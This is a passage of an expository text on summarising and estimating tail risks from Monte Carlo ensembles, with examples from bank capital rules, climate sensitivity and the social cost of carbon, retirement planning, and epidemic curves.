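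Measuring a rare probability takes many more runs than bounding it. The relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of times the event occurs, so an error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences. For a one-in-a-million event, that means about 100 million runs. The bound applies only to the probability within the model, since a disaster whose cause is not in the equations will not occur in any number of runs.

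### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed by drawing extreme inputs more often than the true distribution would, then weighting each run to correct for this. A run's weight is the density of its inputs under the true distribution divided by their density under the distribution used for sampling. The sum of the weights of the runs that exceed a threshold, divided by the total number of runs, is an unbiased estimate of the probability of exceeding that threshold.

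Suppose the analyst wants the probability that the lognormal loss exceeds $10 billion. That requires the standard normal draw Z to exceed 4.605, which happens about twice in a million draws. A million ordinary runs would contain about two such losses, so the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 70%. The analyst can instead draw Z from a normal distribution with mean 4.605. About half the runs then exceed the threshold, and a run exactly at the threshold has a weight of about 1/40,000. With 10,000 of these runs, the relative standard error is about 2.3%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 900 million runs to match that.

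The same weights can be used to estimate percentiles. *An Integrated Approach to Importance Sampling and Machine Learning* (2024) uses an estimator that adds up the weights in order of the output and stops when their share reaches the chosen level. The reduction in variance grows further out in the tail. In a comparison in *Quantile estimation with adaptive importance sampling* (2010), importance sampling reduced the variance by a factor of about 1.8 near the 98th percentile and about 135 near the 99.99th.

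The shifted distribution worked well here because the loss depends on one input and it is obvious which way to shift it. In a large model, several different combinations of inputs may cause severe losses. If the analyst shifts the inputs towards one combination, runs with another may be very rare and have enormous weights. The estimate can then look precise until one of those runs occurs. Heavy-tailed inputs need their own sampling distributions. *Efficient calculation of risk measures by importance sampling* (2009) gives conditions under which the error stays in proportion to the percentile as the analyst moves further into such a tail.

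### Losses without a variance or a mean

The lognormal loss is very skewed, but its mean and variance are finite, so its average eventually settles at the usual rate. For heavier tails that may not be true. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of exceeding a loss x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α for x ≥ m,

where m is the smallest possible loss and α sets how fast the tail thins. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare. If α is 3, it is a thousand times as rare.

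The mean of a positive quantity equals the area under its exceedance curve. For the Pareto distribution, that area is finite only if α is greater than 1, in which case the mean is αm/(α − 1). The mean of the squared loss is the area under 2x times the exceedance probability, and the extra factor of x makes that area finite only if α is greater than 2. So as α falls, the variance becomes infinite at α = 2 and the mean at α = 1. The percentiles are finite for every positive α. The table sets m to 1.

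| α | Mean | Variance | 99th percentile | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | Infinite | 21.5 | 64.6 |
| 0.8 | Infinite | Infinite | 316 | Infinite |

An analyst can often recognize the three cases by plotting the average of the first 100 simulated losses, the first 1,000 and so on. With α = 3, the line wobbles at first and then flattens near 1.5. Multiplying the number of runs by 100 cuts the average's typical error by a factor of ten.

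With α = 1.5, the line does converge to 3, but slowly. It drifts below 3 for long stretches, jumps when a huge loss arrives, and then drifts down again. Using a hundred times as many runs cuts the typical error by a factor of only about 4.6. The software still prints a standard error, because the standard deviation of any finite set of runs is finite. But that figure jumps with each record loss and doesn't measure the real error.

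With α = 0.8, the line has no finite mean to converge to. Each new record is large enough to pull the average up, and the average tends to grow with the fourth root of the number of runs. Raising the number of runs from 10,000 to 100 million would typically make the average about ten times as high.

Real losses are limited by what there is to lose, so in principle they always have a mean, but the analyst has to know the limit to calculate it. With α = 0.8 and a minimum loss of 1, the mean is about 75 if losses are capped at a million and about 310 if they are capped at a billion. Few ensembles would contain a loss near either cap.

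Stock markets appear to be in the milder range. *Scaling of the distribution of fluctuations of financial market indices* (Gopikrishnan, Plerou and colleagues, 1999) estimated α at about 3 for the S&P 500, which implies a finite variance but far more days with extreme moves than a normal distribution would produce. Some estimates of α for pandemic deaths are below 1. The economist Martin Weitzman based an argument about climate policy on an expected loss with no finite value.

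### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A bank's 99% value at risk is the 99th percentile of its loss over a stated period, often one day or ten. It depends on how often losses exceed that level but not on how large those losses are, so two portfolios with the same value at risk can carry very different risks.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of the time | No loss | No loss |
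| 1.5% of the time | $10 million | $10 million |
| 0.5% of the time | $12 million | $1 billion |
| 99% value at risk | $10 million | $10 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | $11 million | $505 million |

Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1% of cases, half of which have the largest loss and half a $10 million loss. A trader whose only limit is value at risk could turn A into B by selling insurance against an event with a 0.5% chance. The premiums would count as profit, and the reported risk would not change.

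Value at risk can also make diversification appear to increase risk. Suppose a loan has a 0.9% chance of losing $100 million. Its 99% value at risk is zero. For two such loans with independent risks, the chance of at least one default is about 1.8%, so their combined value at risk is $100 million. Expected shortfall is $90 million for each loan and about $101 million for the pair, well below the $180 million sum. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013), in *What is the best risk measure in practice?*, call expected shortfall coherent, which means, among other things, that the measured risk of a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts.

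Expected shortfall is simple to estimate from an ensemble. The analyst sorts the losses, reads off the value at risk, and averages the losses at or beyond it, as *The Dynamic Splitting Method with an application to portfolio credit risk* (2015) sets out. This estimate is more sensitive than value at risk to the few largest runs. In portfolio B, an ensemble of 1,000 runs would contain five of the billion-dollar losses on average, but could easily contain two or eight. If the losses have no finite mean, expected shortfall is not finite either.

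### Why expected shortfall is harder to check

Bank supervisors check a risk model by backtesting, which compares its past forecasts with the profits and losses that followed. For value at risk, they can count exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded the forecast. A correct 99% value at risk should have about two or three exceptions in 250 trading days. Expected shortfall is harder to check, partly because so few days fall in the tail and partly because, as Gneiting showed, it is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring function always gives the correct forecast the lowest average score.

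No loss function always makes the average of the worst half of outcomes the best forecast. For example, one investment always loses 10, and another loses 20 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The worst half averages 10 for both. If a fair coin decides which investment a client gets, the client loses 20 with probability 12.5% and 10 with probability 50%, so the worst half averages 12.5. But a loss function that made 10 the best forecast for each investment would also make 10, not 12.5, the best forecast for the client, because the client's average penalty for any forecast is the mean of the average penalties for the two investments.

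Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2015 that value at risk and expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) explains what this means for bank supervision. A suitable loss function has two parts. The first is the lopsided penalty that is lowest at the correct percentile. The second uses that percentile to separate the tail losses and scores the forecast of their average. This works because an average is elicitable once the forecaster has fixed which losses to include.

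Supervisors can compare two models as well as test whether one is adequate. Fissler and colleagues simulated 250 days of returns 10,000 times, with one forecaster who knew each day's mean return and another who knew only the long-run distribution. When the bank used the less informed model, conventional backtests tended to accept it, since it was correct given the information it used, although a better standard model was available. Comparative tests exposed the weakness of the bank's model. They also let the supervisor require the bank to show that its own model beats the standard one.

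### The Basel rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. Its earlier rules for banks' own models of market risk, the risk that prices move against a bank's trading positions, relied on 99% value at risk. In the 2008 financial crisis, trading losses exceeded the capital held against them. The Committee concluded that value at risk failed to capture losses beyond the 99th percentile, and replaced it with 97.5% expected shortfall in the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which it adopted in January 2016 and revised in 2019.

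The lower percentage keeps the two measures nearly equal when losses are normally distributed. With a mean of zero, 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations and 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. In the lognormal example, switching from value at risk to expected shortfall raises the figure from $328 million to about $398 million. Portfolio A's figure falls from $10 million to $8.4 million, while portfolio B's rises from $10 million to $206 million. The rules still use value at risk in backtests, which count exceptions to it.

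Adoption of the revised market risk standards has been slow. According to the Basel Committee, they were in effect in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. Canada and Japan were early adopters. The EU postponed its rules twice and then chose to apply them from 1 January 2027 with three years of relief, including an optional multiplier that offsets increases in capital requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) gives competition with foreign banks as the reason. The Commission is still working on permanent changes, and Wilkes (2026) reported on their likely content on 3 December in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*. The UK plans to apply the standardised approach in 2027 and the rules for internal models in 2028.

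US regulators published a new proposal in March 2026. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*, it would replace value at risk with expected shortfall and take effect two calendar quarters after adoption. On 1 December, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

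Even where the new rules apply, few banks calculate their capital from simulated expected shortfall. They can instead use a standardised approach, with formulas and risk weights set by the regulator. The European Commission describes the adoption of internal models as "very limited" worldwide. One obstacle is that banks need recent, verifiable prices for each source of risk in the model. Another is a test of whether the model explains each trading desk's actual profits and losses. Some desks have failed this test for reasons that may have nothing to do with faults in the model. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that two banks already under the rules, Bank of Montreal and UBS, chose the standardised approach. Bautzer (2026) found in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the EU's temporary relief has done little to change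 banks' minds.

### The "25-standard-deviation" losses of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to trade shares suddenly lost large sums. One Goldman Sachs fund, Global Equity Opportunities, lost more than 30% of its value in a week, and Goldman and outside investors put $3 billion into it. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

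If daily returns followed a normal distribution, the chance of a loss of at least 25 standard deviations on a given day would be about 3 in 10^138. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated that the expected wait for even one such day is vastly longer than the age of the universe. They concluded that a bank reporting such losses was using a wrong model rather than suffering bad luck.

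A heavier tail explains part of the gap. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail exponent matches the value of about 3 found in stock returns, a one-day loss of that size occurs about once in 300 years. One such loss is conceivable, but several in a row would still be extremely unlikely if the days were independent.

More likely, the standard deviation was estimated from calmer times and the losses were connected. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple stock-trading strategy and found that it lost almost 7% over three days, then regained most of that on the fourth. They suggested that one or more large funds had quickly sold similar portfolios, pushing prices against every other fund with the same positions. If so, the losses arose because many funds held the same positions, which a model fitted to past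 returns would not include.

### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model in 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. In January 2012 the office's value at risk rose enough to push the whole bank over its limit. At the end of the month the bank switched the office to a new model, which cut the office's reported one-day 95% value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, but the portfolio was no safer, and traders kept adding to it.

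JPMorgan published its own account in January 2013, in the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses*. The new model's designer had never built a value-at-risk model, and the bank approved the model after limited backtesting. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data by hand from one to the next. In one calculation, a spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average. The sum is twice the average, so every relative change came out at half its correct size. The task force thought this had probably halved the estimated volatility and lowered the value at risk.

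In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

Correcting the spreadsheet would have restored an important warning, but even $129 million did not indicate a loss of billions. That figure estimated the loss on a bad day, whereas this loss built up over months in positions too large to sell quickly. The bank also had a Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimates an extreme loss over a year. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, says that this measure stood at $6.3 billion for the portfolio in early March. A risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The close match with the eventual loss is partly luck, but the estimate had the right order of magnitude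 two months before the bank told the public about the losses.

### The "probability of success" in retirement planning

Financial planners use Monte Carlo simulation to judge whether a household's savings will last through retirement. Each run draws a return for every year, adds it to the balance and subtracts that year's spending. The client usually sees one number, the probability of success, which is the share of runs in which the money lasts to the end of the plan.

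Cooley, Hubbard and Walz (1998) helped popularize the measure in *Retirement Savings: Choosing a Withdrawal Rate That Is Sustainable*, using past market returns instead of simulated ones. They found that a portfolio split equally between US stocks and bonds had supported withdrawals of 4% of the initial balance, raised each year with inflation, in 95% of historical 30-year periods. Planners often quote such a figure without distinguishing among the failures in the other 5%.

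Suppose a retiree has $1 million and withdraws $40,000 at the end of each year for 30 years, with all amounts adjusted for inflation. For simplicity, assume the return is the same every year within a run. If the return is 1%, the money lasts almost 29 years and the retiree misses about $43,500 of planned spending. If it is −2%, the money lasts 20 years and she misses about $397,000. Each of these runs counts as one failure. Similarly, a run with a 4% return, which ends with the full $1 million, counts as one success, as does a run that ends with $1.

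Value at risk is the loss at a chosen probability, and the success rate is the probability of avoiding any loss. Each gives one point on the exceedance curve and leaves out everything beyond it. If two plans both succeed in 90% of runs, but the failures in one resemble the 1% case and those in the other resemble the −2% case, the second has about nine times the expected shortfall.

*Refining the Failure Rate* (Estrada, 2017) proposes a remedy, which is to supplement the failure rate with the number of years by which a failed plan falls short. The statistical difficulties that banks face are much smaller here. The retiree's shortfall can't exceed the $1.2 million she planned to spend, so the average shortfall always exists and a moderate number of runs will estimate it well.

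Some planners defend the success rate by pointing out that real retirees don't keep spending at a fixed rate until the money is gone. They cut back when markets fall, and many have a state pension that continues regardless, so a simulated failure usually means a lower standard of living rather than destitution. A "10% failure" rate therefore shouldn't be read as a 10% chance of ruin. But this makes the size of the shortfall more useful to the client, who has to decide whether she could live with it. She may accept a cut from $70,000 a year to $60,000 at age 90 in exchange for spending more at 65, but may not accept a fall to $30,000 at 80.

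## Climate risk: skewed outcomes and average damage

Climate damage has no agreed ceiling, unlike a retiree's shortfall, and researchers can't backtest a century-long forecast the way a bank backtests a daily one, so they rely heavily on simulation. The results are skewed because symmetric uncertainty about the physics produces a lopsided distribution of warming, and because damage rises faster than temperature.

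### How symmetric feedbacks produce skewed warming

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average surface temperature after a lasting doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. The doubling alone would cause about 1.2°C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Let f be the share of the final warming that such feedbacks supply. The final warming then equals 1.2°C plus f times itself, which rearranges to

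warming = 1.2°C / (1 − f).

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, illustrate the formula with a normal distribution for f that has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of feedback studies of climate models. The mean gives 3.4°C of warming, one standard deviation lower gives 2.5°C, and one standard deviation higher gives 5.5°C. Raising f by one standard deviation therefore changes the warming more than twice as much as lowering it by the same amount.

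To find the mode, write g for 1 − f, which is normal with mean 0.35. The density of the warming is the density of f multiplied by 1.2 / warming², and that factor is proportional to g². Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density is

2 ln g − (g − 0.35)² / (2 × 0.13²).

Setting its derivative to zero gives g² − 0.35g − 2 × 0.13² = 0, so g is about 0.429 and the mode is 2.8°C. Warming rises with f when f is below 1, so the median f gives the median warming, about 3.4°C. About 73% of runs exceed the mode. *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?* (Roe and Armour, 2011) puts the 5th and 95th percentiles of this distribution at 2.1°C and 8.6°C.

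The mean is not finite. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so f reaches 1 or more in about 0.35% of draws, where the formula no longer applies. If those draws are discarded, the mean is still infinite, because values of f just below 1 give enormous warming. For large t, the probability that warming exceeds t degrees is roughly 0.1/t, which is a Pareto tail with α = 1, the value at which the mean becomes infinite.

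The mean is infinite because the distribution includes temperatures that nobody considers plausible. Raising a cap on warming from 100°C to 1,000°C adds only about 0.23°C to the mean. The choice of cap matters more at lower temperatures. Discarding every f above 0.85 limits warming to 8°C and gives a mean of 3.6°C. Raising the cutoff to 0.95 allows warming of up to 24°C and increases the mean to 4.1°C, while the median rises only from 3.3°C to 3.4°C. The mean of such a distribution is hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports the cutoff.

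The mode has a different weakness. Roe and Armour point out that it rises as scientists learn more. Halving the standard deviation of f without changing its mean would raise the most likely warming from 2.8°C to 3.2°C. Someone who followed only that number would think the outlook had worsened, even though the median would not change and the chance of more than 4.5°C would drop from 26% to 10%.

### Is the long tail real?

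Several studies before 2007 had estimated climate sensitivity from observations and found more than a 5% chance that it exceeds 6°C. Annan and Hargreaves, in *Can we believe in high climate sensitivity?*, traced much of that probability to the prior, the distribution that describes a researcher's beliefs before seeing the data. Some researchers had used a prior they called "ignorant", which made every sensitivity from 0 to 20°C equally likely and so already assigned a 70% probability to values above 6°C.

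The data don't correct this belief, because satellite measurements constrain the inverse of sensitivity, and their margin of error includes values near zero, where the implied warming grows without limit. So the upper limit of the prior largely determines the 95th percentile of the result.

Like the mode, a flat prior depends on the scale. Annan and Hargreaves imagine measuring a quantity X as 2, with a standard error of 0.5. The chance that X exceeds 3 is then 2.3% with a flat prior on X, but 7.8% with a flat prior on X⁴.

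They instead took their prior from an older survey of experts and updated it with satellite data, which gave a 90% interval of 1.2 to 3.6°C. Even a prior that put 15% of its probability above 6°C gave an interval of only 1.3 to 4.2°C.

This criticism only partly applies to Roe and Baker, whose formula is equivalent to a flat prior on f. If f is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the prior chance of more than 6°C is 20%, far below 70%. But Annan and Hargreaves also argued that researchers should combine independent kinds of evidence, and a distribution based only on the spread of modelled feedbacks doesn't do that.

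Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, attacked the formula itself. It assumes that the feedbacks stay equally strong however warm the planet becomes. They added a term in the square of the warming, ΔT:

ΔR = (1 − f) ΔT / λ₀ + a ΔT².

Here ΔR is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre, λ₀ is about 0.3, and the coefficient a measures how much the response changes with temperature. At f = 1 the first term vanishes and the warming is √(ΔR/a), which is finite. Zaliapin and Ghil concluded that the extreme sensitivity was an artefact of treating a nonlinear system as linear.

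The dispute was then about the size of a. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity” by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, collected values from published climate models and found that they lay between about −0.06 and 0.06. With a = 0.06, the warming at f = 1 is about 8°C rather than infinite, but most of the skew remains. Roe and Armour measure the skew by dividing the distance from the median to the 95th percentile by the distance from the 5th percentile to the median. A symmetric distribution scores 1, the original formula scores 4.0, and the formula with a = 0.06 scores 2.8. In some of the models a is negative, which increases the skew.

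Zaliapin and Ghil (2011) objected in *Reply to Roe and Baker’s comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity”* that nobody had shown why f should be normally distributed. A narrow distribution, or one with its long tail on the low side, would not produce the skew. Roe and Armour answered that scientists know how much the planet has warmed far better than they know how strongly people have heated it, mainly because of uncertainty about how much sunlight airborne particles reflect. That uncertainty is wide and roughly symmetric, and it carries over to f through the planet's energy balance.

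Roe and Baker had also concluded that foreseeable progress in climate physics would do little to narrow the range of sensitivity. Hannart and two co-authors (2009) disagreed, arguing that better knowledge of the feedbacks would reduce the uncertainty almost in proportion. The arithmetic supports their argument, since halving the standard deviation of f shrinks the 90% interval from 2.1–8.6°C to about 2.6–4.9°C. It was less clear whether anyone could halve it. Roe and Armour thought that substantial progress on the tail would probably require combining several kinds of estimate or comparing regional patterns in models and observations.

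In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave a best estimate of climate sensitivity of about 3°C, with a likely range (at least two chances in three) of 2 to 4.5°C. Its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021 combined evidence from feedback physics, temperature records and ancient climates. The report kept the best estimate at 3°C but narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C. Its very likely range (at least nine chances in ten) was 2 to 5°C, with less confidence in the upper end than in the lower. A simple count of climate models would not have been an adequate substitute for this evidence, because an ensemble of best-estimate models can cut off the tails, as *When tails wag the decision* (Garner and Keller, 2017) demonstrates. The IPCC's ranges still extend further above 3°C than below it, but the 8.6°C that Roe and Armour calculated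 is well outside them.

### From warming to damage

Even moderate skew in temperature matters a great deal if damage rises faster than warming. The table below uses Roe and Baker's distribution with the cutoff at f = 0.85. Damage equals 100 units at 3°C of warming and rises in proportion to the warming, its square or its cube.

| Damage proportional to | Mode | Median | Mean | Mean divided by mode |
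|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming | 93 | 111 | 121 | 1.3 |
| Warming squared | 76 | 123 | 165 | 2.2 |
| Warming cubed | 55 | 137 | 253 | 4.6 |

As the damage curve steepens, the mean rises because the hottest runs contribute more to it. Warming of 8°C does about 7 times as much damage as 3°C if damage rises with the square of warming, and about 19 times as much if it rises with the cube. The mode falls because a steeper curve spreads the hot runs over a wide range of damage and leaves the mild runs bunched at the low end.

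A single run at 3°C gives 100 in every row. That is about 60% of the mean damage if damage rises with the square of warming, and 40% if it rises with the cube. With the square, a run at the mean warming of 3.6°C gives 147, which is still below the mean damage of 165.

These figures depend on the old, wide distribution of sensitivity, and the IPCC's narrower ranges would bring the mean and the mode closer together. But the table also treats the damage curve as known, although economists disagree about its shape, particularly above 4°C, where they have no modern experience to draw on.

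### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the total damage, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To estimate it, an analyst runs a model of the climate and the economy twice with the same random draws, once with the extra tonne and once without. The difference in damage each year is the harm from that tonne. The analyst discounts future harm to a present value, then repeats the calculation with new draws of population, economic growth, climate sensitivity and damage.

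In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) used a large simulation to estimate a mean social cost of $185 per tonne of CO2, with a 5th percentile of $44 and a 95th percentile of $413. The 95th percentile is $228 above the mean, while the 5th is only $141 below it. A lognormal distribution with the same two percentiles has a median of about $135 and a mean of about $170, so the median of the runs is probably well below $185.

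The difference can decide whether a policy passes a cost-benefit test. A regulation that costs $160 for each tonne it avoids passes at $185 and fails at $135. The mean is the right number for that test, because means add up across tonnes. A government that wants protection against bad outcomes also needs the upper percentiles.

The US government used to publish both the average and the 95th percentile of its estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide emissions. In 2010 its interagency working group adopted Roe and Baker's distribution for climate sensitivity, adjusted it to a median of 3°C and cut it off at 10°C. With a 3% discount rate, the group's 2021 update put the average cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $51 and the 95th percentile at $152.

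A few extreme runs can distort an average. *Economic impacts of melting of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* estimates how much melting Antarctic ice adds to the social cost of carbon. It plots the median, the middle half of the runs, a 95% interval, the outermost half-percentiles, and an average that leaves out 0.1% of the runs. Trimming makes the average more stable from one ensemble to the next, but the discarded runs may include the catastrophes readers most want to know about. The outer percentiles on the same chart partly make up for this.

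The choice of model can matter more than the choice of summary. Estrada, Lupi and colleagues (2024), in *Urban and non-urban contributions to the social cost of carbon*, kept the emissions scenario and the discount rate fixed and changed only the damage functions. Their basic version gives a social cost of carbon of $137 per tonne. This rises to $262 with the extra heat that cities trap, to $579 if damage persists in the economy, and to about $1,075 with both. Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus, in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, estimate only $66 under current policies. Tol (2025), in *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon*, reviewed the published estimates and found a large, right-skewed uncertainty. The discount rate was one of the key assumptions, and estimates are much higher if warming slows economic growth instead of only reducing output in a given year.

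### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

The mean is useful for adding up damage only if it is finite. Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the expected loss from climate catastrophes may not be finite, even if temperature has a limit.

His argument starts from the standard assumption that an extra dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich. In a common formula, the value of one more unit of consumption is C^(−η), where C is consumption relative to today's level and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption halves and 10,000 times as much if it falls to 1% of today's level. The amount people should give up now to secure one more unit in the future is proportional to the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures.

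If C = exp(Y), a collapse in consumption corresponds to a large negative Y. When Y is normal with a known spread, the average of exp(−ηY) is finite, because the normal tail thins faster than exp(−ηY) grows. But researchers have to infer the spread from limited data. Allowing for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student's t, whose tail thins only as a power of Y. An exponential outgrows any power, so the average becomes infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin enough for the average to be finite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

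He didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. Capping how much people could lose makes the average finite, but the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cap.

The average value of an extra unit of consumption can depend heavily on how low consumption could fall. In a simple example, there is a 99% chance that consumption stays at today's level and a 1% chance of a catastrophe, after which consumption is equally likely to be anywhere between a floor and today's level. With η = 2, the average value of an extra unit, relative to its value today, is 0.99 + 0.01/floor. If the floor is 10% of today's consumption, the average is 1.09, so the catastrophe has little effect on it. With the same 1% chance of catastrophe, the average is 1.99 if the floor is 1% and 10.99 if it is 0.1%. With the lowest floor, an ensemble of 10,000 runs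 would usually miss the worst outcomes and underestimate the average.

In his reply, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of near-zero consumption must not fall too quickly. Under those conditions society would pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of losing all consumption, and people don't behave that way towards other small risks.

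Nordhaus also tested extreme assumptions in DICE, his model of the climate and the economy. The economy in the model collapsed only when climate sensitivity was very high, damage rose steeply and governments failed to cut emissions, all at once. Governments would probably notice rapid warming before the worst damage arrived and could change course.

Nordhaus's reply is persuasive against an infinite expected loss but less reassuring about finite ones, because the floor in the example above removes the infinity but still changes the answer tenfold. His point about changing course also depends on governments acting in time and on the climate responding before the damage is done. Roe and Armour offer some support on timing, since very high sensitivity would take up to thousands of years to show its full effect. They consider the damage expected this century a better reason for concern than the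 exact shape of the tail.

### The retracted estimate of income losses

Economists can also estimate damage directly from past weather and economic growth, without assuming a damage curve. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published such an estimate in *Nature*, titled *The economic commitment of climate change*. They used records from more than 1,600 regions to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect growth, then projected the effects forward. The median result was a 19% loss of income by mid-century, compared with a world without further climate change. The likely range of 11% to 29% covered uncertainty about the climate and the estimated effects, but not possible errors in the economic records.

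In August 2025, *Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang 2025) reported that faulty data from Uzbekistan had disproportionately influenced the results. The researchers found the problem by removing one country at a time and rerunning the analysis. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100, according to Hsiang's remarks to the *Washington Post*, which appear in The Daily Signal's *Turns Out Major Climate Study Peddled by Media Relied on Bunk Data*. The 6% was well below the published range of 11% to 29%.

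PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to the Uzbek figures for 1995 to 1999, which were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures for later years came from another source, so the data showed a huge false jump in income between 1999 and 2000.

Bearpark and colleagues, and separately Christof Schötz, also objected that the study had not properly accounted for correlation between regions. Neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent regions. For example, in a simple average over 1,600 regions, a correlation of only 0.01 between every pair makes the true standard error about four times what it would be under independence.

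Kotz and his co-authors corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth rates that combined two data sources, added another control for long-term trends and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart.

| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Median income loss by mid-century | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Annual damage (2005 international dollars) | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
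| Damage relative to the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

The data correction and the new controls moved the median, while the allowance for correlation widened the range. The dollar figure fell by 16%, about twice the relative fall in the percentage loss. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) explains that the percentage is a population-weighted average over regions, and that the revision shifted more of the loss to poorer regions, where a given percentage is worth fewer dollars. The 17% figure is therefore the loss in the average person's region, not the share of world output lost.

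How far the revision supports the original finding is open to dispute. PIK says the revised model is less sensitive to Uzbekistan, and that leaving the country out now gives a result within the main range. But a likely range excludes about a third of the probability. If the revised distribution is roughly normal, its 90% interval would run from a gain of about 3% to a loss of about 40%. Pielke, a critic of the study, notes in *Too Big to Fail* (2025) that in the version corrected by Bearpark and colleagues, the losses are not statistically different from zero at any point this century.

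*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the three authors retracted the paper in December 2025. They told Retraction Watch (2025) that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), PIK announced that the three researchers would submit a new version for peer review, and maintained that damage by mid-century would still exceed the cost of cutting emissions.

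By then the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had used the estimate to update its scenarios for the economic effects of climate change, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

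## Epidemic simulations: summarizing whole curves

Most of the climate studies above reduce each run to one number, such as the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Each run of an epidemic model produces a curve of daily values, such as new infections or hospital admissions. Analysts usually summarize the runs separately for each day, which can hide the height of the peak that hospitals need to know.

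### How daily percentiles hide the peak

For each day, the analyst sorts the values from all the runs and marks the median and a few percentiles. Joining the daily medians gives a smooth line, and joining the percentiles gives a band around it. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, use an imaginary island of one million people to show how this method can understate the peak. The island's epidemiologists know everything about an approaching virus except when it will arrive. They simulate the same epidemic with many starting dates and publish the daily percentiles. The islanders therefore prepare for 2,000 to 3,000 infections at the peak, although the peak exceeds 4,000 in every run.

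The error arises because the runs peak on different days. On any one day only a few runs are near their peak, while the others have yet to rise or have already fallen.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose every run has a bell-shaped curve of hospital admissions that peaks at 400 a day and has a standard deviation of 15 days. The peak is equally likely to fall on any day within a 100-day period. For a date in the middle of that period, half the runs peak within 25 days of it, so the median is the height of the curve 25 days from its peak, 400 × exp(−25² / (2 × 15²)), or about 100. A quarter of the runs peak within 12.5 days of it, which puts the 75th percentile at about 283.

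| Daily summary | Highest value it reaches | Peak in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 400 |
| Mean | 150 | 400 |
| 75th percentile | 283 | 400 |
| 95th percentile | 394 | 400 |

The daily medians also understate the total. They add up to about 6,400 admissions over the whole epidemic, but every run has about 15,000. The daily means give the right total, because means are additive, but they spread the admissions over too many days.

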